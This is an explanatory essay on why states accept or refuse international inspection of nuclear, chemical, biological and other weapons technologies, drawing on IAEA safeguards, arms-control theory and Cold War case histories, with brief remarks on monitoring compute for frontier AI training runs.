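# Why states accept international inspection of dangerous technologies, and whether they would accept it for advanced AI

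## What is international verification, and what is it for?

International verification is how states judge whether another state is keeping an agreement. It became a large undertaking during the Cold War, when governments that did not trust each other began to sign treaties limiting nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Its reach is still very uneven. Almost every country has agreed to let international inspectors check its nuclear material, and most have agreed to admit them to chemical plants. But there are no international inspectors for biological laboratories, and rival powers have rarely let each other look at their weapons.

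*Verification in all its aspects* (1995), a United Nations report by a group of government experts, defines verification broadly as collecting, collating and analysing data, then making an informed judgement about whether a party is meeting its obligations. Monitoring is only the gathering of information, and the judgement can come long afterwards. In the 1980s, for example, American satellites photographed a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. Nobody disputed that the radar existed, but there was disagreement about its purpose, and therefore about whether it broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The United States and the Soviet Union had a joint committee for clearing up such ambiguities, and Chayes (2006), in *Security in an Age of Anxiety*, calls the radar the most conspicuous of them.

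The UN experts also divided the methods by whether they need help from the state being monitored. In cooperative monitoring, that state hands over data, gives notice of planned activities, or lets visitors in. States can also watch others without their help, using their own tools such as satellites and seismometers, which diplomats call national technical means. In practice, national technical means can also involve cooperation. During the Cold War, as Chayes recounts, each superpower opened the roofs of its missile silos when the other's satellite was due overhead, so that the camera could confirm that the missiles were still inside.

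### One cycle, from declaration to response

Verification is easiest to follow from start to finish in civilian nuclear power. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised never to make them. They also agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they were not turning civilian nuclear material into bombs. These checks are called safeguards.

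The cycle starts when each state declares how much nuclear material it has and where, as Baker (2023) describes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. The Agency then watches the declared sites, partly from a distance. In 2025, the Agency kept nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras running, verified more than 24,000 seals and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Inspectors also visit the sites to measure the material, compare it with the state's accounts, and check that the building has the layout the state described. The Agency made nearly 3,000 such field verifications that year.

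The Agency then draws a yearly conclusion about each state. The weaker kind covers only the nuclear material a state has declared. The stronger kind, which the Agency calls the "broader conclusion", is that all of the state's nuclear material stayed in peaceful use, which also means the Agency found no sign of a hidden stock. To reach it, the Agency needs the extra information and access that states grant under a voluntary agreement, the Additional Protocol. In June 2026 the European Union noted that the Agency had drawn the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still working towards it for another 63. So even a well-funded system with decades of practice often cannot give the full assurance that people tend to associate with inspection.

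If something looks wrong, inspectors pass the matter to governments. The IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of member states, decides whether a state has broken its agreement. If it has, the Board must call on the state to correct the breach and must report the case to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. What happens next depends on the other states. A second panel of government experts, in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Verification in all its aspects* (2008), distinguished honest mistakes, which call for advice and help, from deliberate violations, which may call for action by the Security Council. The panel also said that an international body may gather and weigh the evidence, but that states keep final responsibility for judging compliance.

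The cycle can also stop partway. The Agency stopped all field verification in Iran in February 2026, its director general told the Board that June (IAEA, 2026). Without visits, much of what the Agency knows about a country's material starts to go out of date.

### Detecting, deterring and reassuring

An IAEA booklet from the early 1980s ties each purpose of safeguards to what the inspected state is doing. If the state is diverting nuclear material, safeguards are meant to detect it. If it is considering diversion, they are meant to deter it. If it is doing neither, they are meant to assure other states of that.

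Detection is only useful if it comes in time. The Agency's technical objective is the "timely detection" of the diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material, which is roughly enough for one bomb, or 8 kg for plutonium. "Timely" means early enough for other states to act before the violator has a bomb.

The booklet describes assurance as the chief value of safeguards and deterrence as subsidiary, although catching cheats gets more attention. Most inspected states are not cheating, but their neighbours cannot see this for themselves, and neighbours who suspect a secret weapons programme may start their own. Another IAEA publication describes the Agency as an "objective international auditor" and says that distrust between states can itself be a motive for seeking the bomb. The rules also put some of the burden of proof on the inspected state. Even if the Agency has not caught anyone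 cheating, it must report when it cannot verify that nothing has gone missing, for instance because a state keeps turning inspectors away.

Inspections can deter cheating without being certain to detect it. Suppose a government would gain G by cheating unnoticed and lose L if caught, and the chance of being caught is p. On average, the government gains from cheating only if (1 − p) × G is greater than p × L, which means p must be smaller than G / (G + L). If L is nine times G, a detection chance of just over 10% is enough to make cheating a losing choice on average. The chance of detection also grows over time. A programme with a 10% risk of discovery each year, independent of the years before, has about a 65% chance of being discovered within ten years.

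The IAEA booklet makes a version of this argument without the algebra. Safeguards must create a "substantial risk" of early detection, and governments must believe the risk is real. The risk need only be high enough that a state determined to get the bomb would choose another route over quietly diverting inspected material. It might withdraw from the treaty, which takes three months' notice and attracts a lot of attention, or build secret facilities, which pose a different and harder problem for inspectors.

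By the same formula, if L is close to zero or G is very large, p has to be close to one, and no inspectorate can achieve that. The booklet conceded that detection might mean little to a state that expected no effective sanctions, and that governments are very reluctant to say in advance how they would respond to a violation. The 2008 UN panel asked for "clear and assured consequences". The formula also assumes that governments weigh gains and losses in this way, which some may not.

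It is hard to measure how well inspection has deterred cheating. Baker looked at the strongest system in each of three nuclear fields (civilian material, US–Russian weapons limits, and test bans) and found no known major failures as of 2023. Weaker earlier systems had missed serious violations. But states made only a few known attempts to cheat under the strong systems, and the record does not show which states inspection deterred and which never wanted to cheat.

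How much uncertainty is tolerable is a political question, and negotiations have failed over it. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so some on-site inspection seemed necessary. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that each number reflected how much doubt that government would accept, rather than a technical finding. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests. Chayes thinks they might have agreed on a complete ban if the Americans had settled for fewer inspections. That is possible, but the two sides also disagreed about how inspections would run and how the treaty should be worded.

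### Two kinds of nuclear verification

People who cite "nuclear inspections" as a model may mean either of two quite different activities. The nuclear policy analysts Panda and McKeon (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, call them intra-state and inter-state verification. Intra-state verification is the IAEA's work of checking that a country's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian. Inter-state verification is used in arms control to check that rivals keep to agreed limits on their weapons or weapons tests.

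The tasks differ in who inspects, what they look for and who judges the results. The IAEA's inspectors are international officials who check for missing nuclear material at power stations and fuel plants, mostly in countries that have given up nuclear weapons. Under the US–Soviet missile treaties, the inspectors were officers of the rival power who visited bases and factories to count weapons that both sides were allowed to own up to a limit. No international board ruled on the results, so each government judged for itself whether the other had complied.

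Verification between states has no standard form either. Panda and McKeon contrast the global network that detects nuclear tests, which works entirely from a distance, with the extremely intrusive checks under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. The essay *If you can't trust then verify* describes how, under such checks, American inspectors were stationed outside a Russian missile factory for two decades and x-rayed any container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors monitored a plant in Utah.

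Inspection by a rival is a lot for a state to accept. *The politics of verification*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in the 1980s, says that the methods of arms control monitoring are indistinguishable from those of military intelligence, and that data one office uses to confirm compliance can help another aim its missiles. This is the transparency–security trade-off, and it explains much of why inspection between states is so much rarer than inspection by the IAEA.

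### Inspectors and intelligence agencies

States rely on their own intelligence services as well as international inspectors, and Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, argues that the two have complementary strengths. International inspectors have legitimacy, which helps them gain access to sites. They can measure what a state has declared and settle an accusation by visiting the site in question. Intelligence agencies cannot request access, but they are more flexible and better at finding the first hint of something hidden. A spy or a satellite may find a suspicious, undeclared building in the desert, for example.

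Intelligence agencies pass tips to the inspectors. Treaties generally allow this, and Acton found that it had become more common, particularly during the IAEA's investigation of Iran. It remains controversial because sharing a secret may expose how the agency got it, and an inspectorate that acts on one country's tips may look like that country's tool.

Tips can also be wrong. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US government showed the Security Council satellite images of trucks that it wrongly labelled mobile weapons laboratories. Chayes judges that the UN inspectors then in Iraq were closer to the truth than American intelligence. That episode is the best argument for having inspectors on the ground who don't work for any single government, even when a government has far better satellites than they do.

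### Which technologies have inspectors

Arms control agreements on more dangerous weapons tend to have stricter checks, but there are large exceptions. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored the checks in 31 agreements from 0 to 100, using criteria such as how deep inspectors' access goes and whether visits happen automatically or only on request. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average. START I, a US–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, scored highest at 59, but the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans weapons that could in principle kill on a comparable scale, scored 19. The exact numbers depend on weights that the researchers chose. They attribute the exceptions to the politics of each negotiation. The two superpowers had equal reason, and equal ability, to demand strict checks of each other.

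Political conditions also change. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement (Perry World House, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, 2026).

| Technology | Main agreement | Who checks, and how | Position in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian nuclear material | Non-Proliferation Treaty | IAEA: declarations, measurement, cameras, seals, visits | Operating, but field work in Iran stopped in February | Xinhua; IAEA |
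| Chemicals | Chemical Weapons Convention | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons: declarations, visits to industrial plants | Operating | UN Office for Disarmament Affairs |
| Nuclear tests | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | About 300 sensor stations; on-site inspection only once the treaty is in force | Sensors operating, treaty not in force | Baker |
| US and Soviet/Russian missiles | INF Treaty, START I, New START | Each other: data exchange, satellites, visits | No treaty in force | Perry World House |
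| Biological agents | Biological Weapons Convention | No inspectors | No verification protocol | Wan and colleagues |

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, has no row because no treaty provides for inspecting it. Developers create these models in training runs, in which thousands of specialised chips in data centres process enormous amounts of data, often for weeks or months. Many proposals for verification start with the computing power these chips supply, known as compute, because data centres and their power supplies are large physical objects that outsiders can find.

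Daley examines one such proposal, in which the United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run above an agreed amount of compute and submit it to monitoring. The proposal partly resembles both nuclear models. Most of the sites would belong to private companies doing commercial work, as with the power stations the IAEA inspects, and the records would go to a technical secretariat run jointly by the two governments. But the agreement would be between two rivals, as with the missiles.

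## Why do states that want limits often refuse inspections?

Two rivals that both stopped building weapons could often keep the same balance of power for much less money, yet rivals seldom agree to stop. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the usual explanation, that each expects the other to cheat, is incomplete, because a state can show that it is not cheating by letting its rival inspect. But the same inspection may help the rival plan an attack. Coe and Vaynman work out when this transparency–security trade-off makes a deal impossible, even between governments that would both gain from one.

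### How closely a rival must watch

Their model has two states: an arming state that could secretly build new weapons, and a monitoring state that wants to prevent it. (An appendix shows that the results are similar when both can arm.) In each period, the monitoring state offers a settlement of their dispute. The arming state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer, and then whether to start arming in secret. Arming costs money and may fail. If it succeeds, everyone finds out, because the arming state wants its rival to know and make a better offer. If it fails, the monitoring state may or may not notice the attempt.

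A deal means that the arming state refrains from arming and gets a more generous settlement in return. If the monitoring state catches it cheating, the generosity ends and the two go back to arming or to war. The arming state has no reason to cheat in secret as long as

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

The symbols mean:

- δ: how much a state values the next period compared with this one
- λ: the chance that secret arming succeeds within one period
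- τ: the chance that the monitoring state detects an attempt that has failed so far
- S: the surplus from the deal, meaning what the two states save between them by avoiding an arms race or war
- k: the cost of trying to arm
- G: what the arming state gains if it succeeds, compared with its position if its rival catches and punishes it

The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain minus the cost of cheating. A state that cheats loses its share of the surplus if it succeeds, because the deal is then over, or if it fails and the rival notices. S appears in full because the monitoring state could offer at most the whole surplus as a reward.

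For an illustration, let δ = 0.9, S = 1, k = 0.2 and G = 4, and change only the speed of arming.

| Chance of success per period (λ) | Expected gain from cheating | Expected loss from cheating | Detection needed (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.09 + 0.81τ | about 9% |
| 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.18 + 0.72τ | about 47% |
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.27 + 0.63τ | about 97% |

When arming becomes three times as likely to succeed, the monitoring state needs about eleven times the detection rate. Just above λ = 0.3, even certain detection would not be enough. This illustration exaggerates slightly because it holds S and G fixed, while in the full model both depend on how the two states would fare without a deal. Coe and Vaynman also assume each period is short, which keeps λ small.

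The condition means that a country with an advanced nuclear industry needs closer watching than one starting from scratch, because the advanced country could secretly build a bomb sooner. It also means that a limit of a hundred warheads is easier to monitor than a complete ban, because a few hidden warheads matter less when everyone has a hundred.

A state can sometimes reach the necessary detection rate with its own satellites and spies. Coe and Vaynman call a deal monitored this way a closed deal, because the other side stays closed to inspectors. If satellites and spies are not enough, the only possible deal is an open one, with inspections or other cooperative monitoring.

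### How much access is safe

Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat and however little the two sides trusted each other. The monitoring state would lose nothing by trying a deal, because with perfect monitoring it would see any cheating at once and could respond just as it would have done without the deal.

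More thorough inspections reveal more about the arming state, which gives the monitoring state a greater advantage in a war or an arms race. With enough access, the monitoring state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal, and it cannot credibly promise not to. The arming state can also abandon the deal by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. A deal can last only if its total value is at least the sum of what each side could get by abandoning it, which limits how much access the arming state can safely give.

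Suppose in the illustration that any access giving more than a 60% chance of detection (an invented figure) would be unsafe. At λ = 0.1, the two states could agree on any level of inspection that gives a 9% to 60% chance of detection. At λ = 0.3, the monitoring state needs a 97% chance, so no level of inspection would satisfy both states, even if both sincerely want limits. More patient negotiation would help only if it changed one of these numbers.

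How much inspection a state will accept depends on what else inspectors would see while checking for violations. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on making nuclear material for bombs with a ban on turning that material into bombs. Inspectors could check the first ban at a small number of large plants. To check the second, they might have to visit many military bases, because the work is small in scale and looks like ordinary explosives testing. Inspections would also reveal less about a country whose nuclear plants belong to civilian firms and whose newspapers already report on the army than about one that keeps everything secret.

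A neutral inspectorate could in principle solve the problem by reporting only whether a state was complying. But both sides would have to believe that it was impartial and that the other's spies had not infiltrated it.

### Warships and aircraft between the world wars

The great naval powers signed treaties in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 that limited their large warships but did not provide for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow its progress. The British Admiralty considered inspection "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships and guns. Spies might miss a small excess in a ship's weight, but the Admiralty did not think that mattered much.

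The same governments also discussed limits on aircraft and armies but agreed on none. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Adequate checks would have required inspectors. The Allies had already imposed inspections on Germany after the First World War, and Coe and Vaynman cite British and French officials who thought these had worked. The officials may have overrated them. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) cites the historian Richard Shuster, who found that the inspectors struggled to tell military machinery from civilian. One German firm disguised its artillery production as railway work.

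France insisted on inspections and Britain refused them. British stocks of war material had run down badly, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised in the Treaty of Locarno to help protect France from a German attack, and ministers feared that inspectors would reveal it could not keep that promise. The United States did not want Japan to learn about American defences in the Philippines.

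The American worry fits the model well, and the British one fits it more loosely, because Britain most wanted to keep its secret from a friendly government and risked losing credibility if the secret got out. In both cases, though, the secret was a real military weakness that had nothing to do with cheating.

Another possible explanation is that governments were trying to limit offensive weapons and leave defensive ones alone. Coe and Vaynman looked for evidence of this in the conference transcripts and in internal British and American papers, and found little sign that the distinction decided anything. Governments tended to describe whichever weapons they relied on most as defensive.

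### Iraq, 1991–2003

After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and created a commission of inspectors, UNSCOM, to work alongside the IAEA. American investigators concluded after the 2003 invasion that Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but planned to restart them once sanctions ended. Yet Iraq had kept obstructing inspectors, even though this did the country great harm.

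Coe and Vaynman, drawing on the work of the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, think Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections to protect himself. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved either presidential palaces or the Special Security Office. Inspectors had good reason to visit the palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and running his bodyguard.

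Saddam's fears were reasonable. The United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. The CIA had placed people in the inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings of his meetings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

Senior officials in Washington mostly took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, though some intelligence analysts suggested that concern for the regime's security might partly explain it. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before 1991 and most of its biological programme for years afterwards, and the outside world learned their full extent only when Saddam's son-in-law defected. After that, a lack of evidence reassured nobody, and American intelligence agencies relied almost entirely on presumption when they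 concluded in 2002 that Iraq still had active programmes.

Coe and Vaynman also claim that Iraq would have accepted inspections, however intrusive, if they had not endangered the regime, and that there would then have been no war. This seems too strong. In the early 1990s Iraq did have programmes to hide, and it hid them with the help of the same office that protected Saddam, so it is hard to tell whether Iraq obstructed inspectors because he feared a coup or because it was cheating. A government that hoped to resume its programmes later would also have disliked permanent inspections, even if they involved no spying. It is also unclear whether the United States would have stopped trying to remove Saddam in exchange for proof that he had disarmed. The evidence for their account is better for the years after 1996, when Iraq had much less to hide but kept obstructing inspections.

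### From "anytime, anywhere" to the factory gate

The INF Treaty of 1987 is their main example of a severe trade-off that became mild. The missiles were small and travelled on mobile launchers, often at night, so satellites could not keep count of them. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded "anytime, anywhere" inspections of missile-related sites. The Soviet Union refused, arguing that inspectors would use the visits to study its weapons.

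American officials then began to consider that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in the United States and might learn about stealth technology, radar and manufacturing methods. Critics inside the government called the idea the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into the factory that made the Kellogg's cereal. The CIA advised abandoning on-site inspections altogether. Coe and Vaynman also cite evidence that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted, because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse and take the blame.

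The Americans eventually settled for permanent monitoring at one factory on each side, plus short-notice visits to listed sites. The Soviet factory made the SS-25 missile, which the treaty allowed but which looked very similar to the banned SS-20. The two missiles had identical first stages. Inspectors could have told them apart by opening every container, but they would have learned a lot about the SS-25 in the process. Engineers therefore designed an x-ray scanner for the factory gate that measured the second stage, where the missiles differed, without opening the container. The Soviets later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the rules allowed. American officials accepted the whole arrangement knowing that it would miss some violations.

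Soviet views on inspection changed too. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986 about inspections of conventional forces, the head of the General Staff objected that foreigners would "see all that shame", meaning how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were. The political leaders outvoted him. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later wrote that the resistance to inspections had basically been an effort to hide weaknesses and inadequacies. By 1987 Soviet negotiators were offering to let inspectors inside missile factories, although the Americans had asked only to stand at the gates.

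*Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman 2021) concludes from this that a government's view of how much secrecy it needs can change. That is probably right, but it creates a problem for the theory. If the severity of the trade-off depends on what leaders believe, and leaders who want a treaty persuade themselves that the risk is small, then the trade-off may be a result of the decision to sign rather than a cause of it. The factory scanner is better evidence for the theory because it reduced what a rival could actually learn.

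### Which technologies are hard to inspect

Coe and Vaynman explain why the trade-off blocks deals but say less about which weapons it affects most. Vaynman and Volpe try to predict this from two features of a technology.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop it, how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly someone could convert a civilian version. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which depends partly on how cheap it is. Inspectors need closer access when military and civilian uses look alike, and that access reveals more information unrelated to the inspection when the technology is widely used.

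*Dual Use Deception* applies this to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms. Five of these changed enough over time to count twice, which makes 29 episodes. The table follows the paper's classification and shows how many episodes in each group produced an agreement of any kind.

| Military and civilian uses | How widely used | Expected result | Episodes | With an agreement | Examples |
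|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrowly | Few obstacles to agreement | 2 | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970 |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrowly | Intrusive inspection of a limited set of activities | 6 | 3 | Nuclear technology |
| Easy to tell apart | Widely | Satellites and spies, or restricted inspections | 16 | 16 (3 imposed on defeated states) | Warships, aircraft, artillery |
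| Hard to tell apart | Widely | A "dead zone" with almost no agreements | 5 | 1 | Cyber weapons, recent drones |

A nuclear fuel plant can also make material for a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside to check what it is making. States can accept this more easily because armed forces and economies use nuclear technology for only a few purposes, often at isolated sites. An inspector at a fuel plant therefore learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft.

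Spacecraft moved from the easiest group to the hardest. In the 1960s satellites did only a few jobs, and American intelligence could usually tell what a Soviet one was for. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which banned nuclear weapons in orbit, had no inspections because the United States thought it could manage without them. By the late 1970s spacecraft could manoeuvre and dock with each other, and a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also wreck it. Armies and businesses also depended on satellites for many more purposes.

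The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons, and failed each time. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that it was a civilian craft, but struggled to find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that the inspections needed to improve verification might expose too much. The talks were stuck even before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, although the two governments had signed a missile treaty that June. Some historians nonetheless put more weight on the general breakdown in US–Soviet relations after the invasion.

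Vaynman and Volpe expect artificial intelligence to land in the dead zone too.

### How good is the evidence?

By the paper's own scoring, 23 of the 29 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately, five are neutral, and none counts against it. Results this favorable suggest the scoring may have been somewhat generous.

Chemical and biological technology are the most worrying case for the theory. Since the 1950s, both have had the same scores: military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, military use is narrow, and civilian use is wide. The theory has no rule for deciding in advance which group such a mixture belongs to. Vaynman and Volpe looked at the negotiations, found that commercial secrecy had been a bigger obstacle for biology, and put biology in the dead zone and chemicals among the technologies that states can inspect. They may have the history right, but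 a classification that depends on studying the negotiations first doesn't do much to show that the theory can predict their outcome.

The rules for counting support are also loose. Among technologies that are hard to distinguish but narrowly used, it is hard to see what result would have counted as a failure. The theory leads one to expect intrusive inspections for this group, and the nuclear case fits. But early long-range rockets, where talks failed, also count as strong support, and so does the 1925 Geneva Protocol on chemical and biological warfare, which had no inspections.

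On the other hand, they tried to include every modern weapon technology, not just examples that suited the theory. They left out components and general-purpose technologies such as semiconductors and electricity, but including those would have made the theory look even better. Most would have scored as hard to distinguish and widely used, and no treaty limits them.

The raw counts give some reason to think distinguishability matters. All 18 episodes with easily distinguished weapons produced some kind of agreement, compared with 4 of the other 11. The evidence for integration is weaker. Integration seems to affect what kind of monitoring states accept more than whether they reach an agreement, and the groups that would test its effect further contain only five or six episodes each.

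Coe and Vaynman chose their cases for variety in period, weapons and countries. The rivalries they studied account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the rivalries, not how much arming the trade-off caused. They closely examined two pairs of Cold War negotiations, but Soviet internal records are thinner than American ones.

The two theories explain one of these pairs differently. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missile numbers with extensive inspections, but no agreement followed. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile launchers, in SALT I, without any inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, which could see launch silos but not the missiles in them, so the negotiators limited launchers. Vaynman and Volpe credit changes in the rockets. In the early 1960s Soviet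 missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, but later the missiles went into silos and the space rockets did not. Coe and Vaynman also mention a simpler explanation in a footnote, that a freeze in 1964 would have kept the Soviet Union behind in missile numbers. All of these things changed within a few years of each other, so we can't tell from this case which mattered most.

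### Telling fear from pretext

A government that wants to cheat, or just does not want a treaty, can say it is worried about espionage, so public statements are poor evidence of why states refuse inspections. In the 1980s SIPRI described the Soviet view that inspection before disarmament amounts to espionage, and the American view that promises without inspection are empty. It saw little reason to doubt that both sides meant what they said, though a sincere belief can also serve the interests of the government that holds it.

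Private records are more useful than public statements because officials had no foreign audience to impress. The British cabinet papers and Saddam's recordings show officials worrying about exposure. In 1951 the CIA likewise told the US government that more inspection would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide things but would also increase the risk of giving away American secrets.

In 1959, while the Soviet Union was resisting inspections at home, it accepted them in Antarctica, where they would not reveal secrets about its military sites. This suggests that its objection was not simply to inspection itself.

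Even then, the motives can be mixed. Soviet generals in the 1980s did have something to hide, but Shevardnadze's account suggests it was partly their own incompetence. An inspector's report could have gotten them fired without making the country less safe. The model treats each state as a single actor, so it can't account for a secret that threatens only some people in the government.

### Who decides what is adequate?

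Gallagher (1990) argues in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* that states agree on verification when the most important players, at home and abroad, want the treaty and believe that workable checks will not be too burdensome. No monitoring system is perfect, so players who want to block the treaty can always find a remaining doubt and call it unacceptable. She also blames the superpowers for treating verification as a contest, which increased the temptation to cheat and to spy, and argues for more joint decisions. Her later book follows the test-ban talks into the 1990s and describes how supporters had to build coalitions slowly, within and between governments.

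The 1963 dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year fits this account well, though Coe and Vaynman's argument can explain part of it. The Soviet Union had long described compulsory inspections as a cover for espionage. According to a paper written for the US arms control agency that year, its main worry was military, because inspectors might collect information on targets. But Khrushchev had already offered three inspections, and four more seem unlikely to have revealed much more. It seems more likely that each government chose a number it thought it could defend at home. However, the two sides also disagreed about how inspections would be conducted, and that may have mattered more for espionage than the number of inspections.

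Later arguments over a test ban followed a similar pattern. A state can muffle the seismic signal of a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. According to Daley, opponents of a ban assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and keep the test secret. Neither side could derive an acceptable level of risk from its technical arguments. *The politics of verification: Limiting the testing of nuclear weapons* (*Science & Global Security*, 1993) accuses opponents of misrepresenting the uncertainties in American monitoring. It concludes that the main obstacle to further limits was the attitude of several US administrations, not the difficulty of verification.

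Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic disputes about verification are difficult only because of the trade-off between confirming compliance and protecting secrets. If inspections revealed no secrets, a government could end the dispute by adopting whatever checks its most suspicious critics demanded.

This works for critics who are really worried about cheating, but not for those who oppose the treaty itself, since they can always find another objection. Gallagher ends her history with the Reagan administration's announcement that a complete ban on nuclear tests was not a priority, even if the United States could verify it satisfactorily.

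Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that both governments must be open to a deal before negotiators can balance inspection against security, and that at the start of 2024 they did not seem to be. In the Cold War, the danger of having no agreement did not feel real until the Cuban missile crisis.

If Coe and Vaynman are right about a particular negotiation, a better sensor or a narrower inspection might save it, but if Gallagher is right, supporters first have to win over or outvote the treaty's opponents. The INF talks had both a new scanner and a Soviet leadership willing to overrule its generals within about two years, and nobody can say whether either would have been enough alone.

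## Why did states without nuclear weapons accept inspectors?

For most of the Cold War, the superpowers refused to admit each other's inspectors, while most other countries agreed to let international officials into their nuclear plants. They agreed even though the rules exempted the five countries that already had nuclear weapons. Governments first admitted inspectors to individual reactors they had bought abroad, and later to their entire civilian nuclear industry.

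### From world control to single reactors

The United States, Britain and Canada made the first public proposal for nuclear safeguards in November 1945, according to *Nuclear Safeguards* (Fischer, 2007). They offered to share atomic knowledge once there were acceptable safeguards that applied to everyone.

In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a much more ambitious plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, and no great power could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would hand over its bombs only when the system was working. The advisers behind an earlier American draft had concluded that inspection alone would fail, because a country running its own enrichment plants would always be close to having a bomb.

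The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with a ban on the weapons first and controls later. Each government asked the other to take the bigger risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its bomb project while the United States still had a monopoly. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its monopoly with no way to check what the Soviet Union did next. A UN commission endorsed Baruch's proposal in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not go further without Soviet consent. Probably no version would have satisfied Stalin, whose scientists were already working on a bomb.

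President Eisenhower proposed something far smaller in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. The nuclear powers would donate nuclear material to a bank run by an international agency, which would distribute it for peaceful projects and check how the recipients used it. The proposal led to the founding of the IAEA in 1957, but the bank was little used. Fischer, who worked at the Agency from its first year, writes that nuclear power was much further from being competitive than Eisenhower had imagined, and that there was a glut of nuclear material. For several years the Agency "had no safeguards and nothing to safeguard".

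In the meantime, the United States checked its own nuclear exports. From 1958 the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which West Germany, France, Italy and the Benelux countries had set up, inspected its own members. Some exports had no checks. Quester (1972), in *Soviet Policy on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, notes that the Soviet Union did not strictly control the reactors and fuel it exported in the late 1950s, and thinks this carelessness helped China develop the bomb it tested in 1964.

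The superpowers' dispute over inspecting each other also held the Agency back. The Soviet Union opposed the Agency's inspections until 1963, and Quester suggests that neither side wanted to make a concession on civilian reactors that might weaken its position on disarmament. Ireland proposed UN resolutions against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958 and 1960. The United States abstained on both, complaining that they did not mention verification.

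The Agency adopted its first inspection system in 1961, for small reactors only, and extended it to larger ones in 1964. Until 1970, inspection was mostly tied to particular shipments, as the safeguards official Jennekens explained in the IAEA's *Bulletin*. A country that bought a reactor accepted inspectors at that reactor, but if it then built another by itself, nobody had a right to inspect the new one.

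### The treaty and the objections to it

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 closed that gap by extending inspection to all the peaceful nuclear activities of members without nuclear weapons. In return, the treaty recognised their right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

The superpowers first had to settle a dispute about West Germany. The United States was promoting a Multi-Lateral Force, a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with mixed crews from NATO countries, and the Soviet Union feared that this would bring West Germany closer to getting its own bomb. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes how the two governments reached an understanding on NATO's nuclear arrangements between 1964 and 1966. They then wrote the treaty's first two articles, which ban the transfer and acquisition of nuclear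 weapons. Alberque (2017) credits the treaty's success to a final text that met the concerns of both alliances and the neutral countries.

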